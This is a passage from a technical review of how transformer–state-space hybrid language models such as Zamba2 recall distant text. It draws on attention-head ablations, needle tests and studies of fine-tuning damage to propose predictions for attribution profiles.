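Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, but disabling attention shows only that it is necessary. The recurrence may also contribute. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) tested both parts of a hybrid made from Llama-3.2-1B. The hybrid kept the 20 attention heads that mattered most for retrieval, and the other 492 were converted into state-space heads. Disabling heads one at a time showed that retrieval was concentrated in attention but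 also depended on some state-space heads, since 11 of the 20 attention heads and 5 of the state-space heads proved critical.

The recurrence also helps with long texts in ways that a needle test may miss. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) converted the same transformer into several hybrids, some with state-space layers and some with sliding-window attention, in *Priming*. The state-space versions did at least 5.5% better on long-context tests than the sliding-window versions, even when the windows used two to four times as much storage. A compressed record of the whole text was more useful than an exact record of its latest part, at least in models that also had some full attention layers.

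Recall also depends on how the layers are arranged. Lee and colleagues compared hybrids that run Mamba and attention one after the other with hybrids that run them in parallel. The sequential models recalled more from short contexts, and the parallel models recalled more from long ones. Attention in these models covered only the latest 2,048 tokens, so information from further back had to pass through Mamba for at least part of the way. In Zamba2, by contrast, attention can reach the whole context.

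### Tests on Zamba2

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced recall to a small number of heads that work in two steps. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a "gather" head collects the content of each option at the option's last token, often a line break. In a later layer, an "aggregate" head compares those tokens and passes on the one that fits the question. Bick and colleagues found both steps in transformers and in pure Mamba models, but Mamba's weights also fell on neighbouring tokens.

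Disabling nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B, without changing the Mamba-2 layers, lowered its MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores on knowledge tasks that require little recall stayed at about 70%. The nine heads had been chosen for their importance to MMLU, which makes a large drop less surprising.

Bick and colleagues avoided that problem in a broader test by ranking heads on a separate task, in which the model looks up values in a made-up dictionary. They then disabled the top-ranked heads and measured several abilities. In SWDE, the model extracts facts from web pages. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, chosen so that people can guess the word from the whole passage but not from the last sentence. Llamba-8B is a pure Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B.

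| Model | Heads disabled | SWDE, % | MMLU, % | LAMBADA, perplexity | Knowledge tasks, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 90.8 | 68.1 | 3.4 | 68.5 |
| | 20 | 79.5 | 38.1 | 6.8 | 64.8 |
| Llamba-8B | 0 | 20.0 | 60.7 | 4.1 | 69.1 |
| | 20 | 18.6 | 59.0 | 7.0 | 68.6 |
| Zamba2-2.7B | 0 | 89.5 | 55.7 | 4.2 | 66.8 |
| | 20 | 74.4 | 37.2 | 22.2 | 62.6 |
| Zamba2-7B | 0 | 91.7 | 65.1 | 3.1 | 70.6 |
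| | 20 | 75.1 | 57.3 | 5.2 | 67.5 |
| | 60 | 39.6 | 36.2 | 19.8 | 66.5 |

With all heads working, Zamba2-7B matches the transformer on SWDE, while the pure Mamba-2 model finds only a fifth of the facts. The Mamba-2 model's knowledge is about as good, so the gap is in recall, and a few attention blocks are evidently enough to close it.

LAMBADA is the most relevant column for attribution because it measures next-word prediction. Disabling 20 heads in Zamba2-2.7B raised the average loss by about 1.7, far more than disabling 20 heads in Llama did, so Zamba2's attention heads matter a great deal for words that depend on the wider passage. Llamba's perplexity on LAMBADA rose almost as fast as Llama's. Bick and colleagues describe Llamba's decline as slow because its recall is spread over many weak heads, which fits its MMLU results but not its LAMBADA results.

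The researchers disabled only attention heads in Zamba2, so these figures don't show how much its Mamba-2 layers contribute. Some evidence comes from another model, Llama-3.1-8B, in which Bick and colleagues replaced each layer with a Mamba-2 layer trained to imitate it. This lowered the model's MMLU score from 67% to 33%. Restoring one of the original attention layers raised the score to 50%, and restoring only one head from that layer raised it to 44%. Restoring most other layers had little effect or lowered the score.

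Nunez, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Expansion Span*, ran needle tests on Zamba2-1.2B, the hybrid in the five-model attribution comparison. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Needle and haystack | 1K tokens | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in repetitive filler | 100 | 99.2 | 99.4 | 0 |
| Number in essays | 100 | 100 | 75.0 | 0 |
| Long identifier in essays | 94.4 | 75.4 | 37.6 | 0 |

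Zamba2 almost always finds the needle at 1,000 tokens, which is longer than the contexts in Proietti and colleagues' study. Low attribution on distant words in that study is therefore unlikely to reflect an inability to recall them.

The zeros at 8,000 tokens have a different cause, since Zamba2 was trained on contexts of at most 4,096 tokens. A Mamba-2 model from another study, trained differently, still found 30% of the numbers hidden in filler text at that length. If Zamba2's recurrent layers kept a usable copy of the needle, Zamba2 should have found some too. Its complete failure suggests that recall depends on attention, which had not been trained at such distances. After Nunez and colleagues fine-tuned Zamba2 on longer texts, using a form of attention that retrieves relevant blocks of earlier tokens, it found 34–42% of the needles at 8,000 tokens.

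### Fine-tuning can damage distant recall

Later training can also weaken a hybrid's attention layers. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied HypeNet, a family of transformers converted into hybrids. Most of HypeNet's layers use linear attention, a close relative of state-space layers. They fine-tuned the models on worked solutions to maths problems, which improved the models' reasoning. The accuracy of the largest model, HypeNet-9B, on one needle test changed as follows.

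| HypeNet-9B | 32K tokens | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 64.2 | 95.8 | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| After training on worked solutions | 89.0 | 64.2 | 17.4 | 9.4 |
| Same, with old query and key weights restored | 92.6 | 100 | 44.0 | 19.6 |
| After ordinary instruction tuning | 86.4 | 97.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |

Recall improved at the shortest length but fell sharply at the longest. Restoring the original query and key weights in the attention layers, which determine which tokens each head attends to, recovered part of the lost recall. Ordinary instruction tuning did not cause a similar drop, so fine-tuning alone does not explain it.

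To explain the damage, Zhou and colleagues model a worked solution as a chain of steps, each depending only on the one before. They prove that, under this assumption, the gradient of the loss with respect to an attention score shrinks exponentially with distance, so training adjusts the queries and keys mainly for nearby words. In the most affected layer of HypeNet-5B, 25 of the 32 heads shifted towards shorter distances.

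But this explanation is incomplete. The researchers found that tokens in worked solutions recur over longer distances than tokens in ordinary prose, so worked solutions are not more local in every sense. The damage also varies. When they trained HypeNet-5B on a different set of reasoning examples, its accuracy on the hardest needle test at 256K tokens rose from 75.2% to 91.4%. They did not test Mamba hybrids such as Zamba2. Still, two hybrids with the same architecture can clearly differ in how well they recall distant text, so an attribution profile measured before fine-tuning may not hold afterwards.

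### What this predicts for hybrid attribution profiles

On ordinary prose, a hybrid's average attribution profile should look much like those of other models, with most attribution on recent words. Few predictions require the kind of recall these tests measure, so averaging over a whole chapter would hide its effect. The differences between models should appear in predictions that depend on one distant word. When Zamba2 predicts "Ilse" after "shook hands with", attribution should peak sharply at the earlier mention of the name, and disabling the critical attention heads should remove most of that peak. In a pure Mamba model, the peak should be lower and shrink faster with distance.

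The peak should also grow unevenly with depth. If attention does most of the retrieval, the share of "Ilse" in the hidden state at "with" should jump at some of the six layers that use the shared block and change little between them. At deeper layers, a gather head may already have copied the name to the full stop after "1911". A score for hidden positions would then be high at the full stop, while a score traced back to the input would still be high at "Ilse".

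The primacy peak is harder to predict. Zamba2 has a high peak with Gradient × Input, and the evidence for one in pure Mamba is mixed. If attention causes Zamba2's peak, the peak should shrink when the attention output is weaker, as Herasimchyk and colleagues found in transformers. If it stays the same, the recurrence or the attribution method is the more likely cause.

The studies described here test these predictions only in part. Proietti and colleagues computed Zamba2's profile on stories, with all its components working. Bick and colleagues disabled its attention heads but measured task scores instead of attributions. Lee and colleagues came closest by calculating how strongly each token in their own hybrids depends on earlier ones. Dependence was strongest in models that use an extra attention layer to merge the outputs of Mamba and attention, which were also the best at recall overall.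 But they averaged over all earlier tokens, so their result doesn't show how dependence varies with distance. LAMBADA passages would suit a direct test, because their last words depend on the wider passage and disabling heads in Zamba2 is known to make it worse at predicting them. Researchers could compute the attribution profile for each last word with the critical heads on and off, and see which distances receive a smaller share of attribution when the heads are off.
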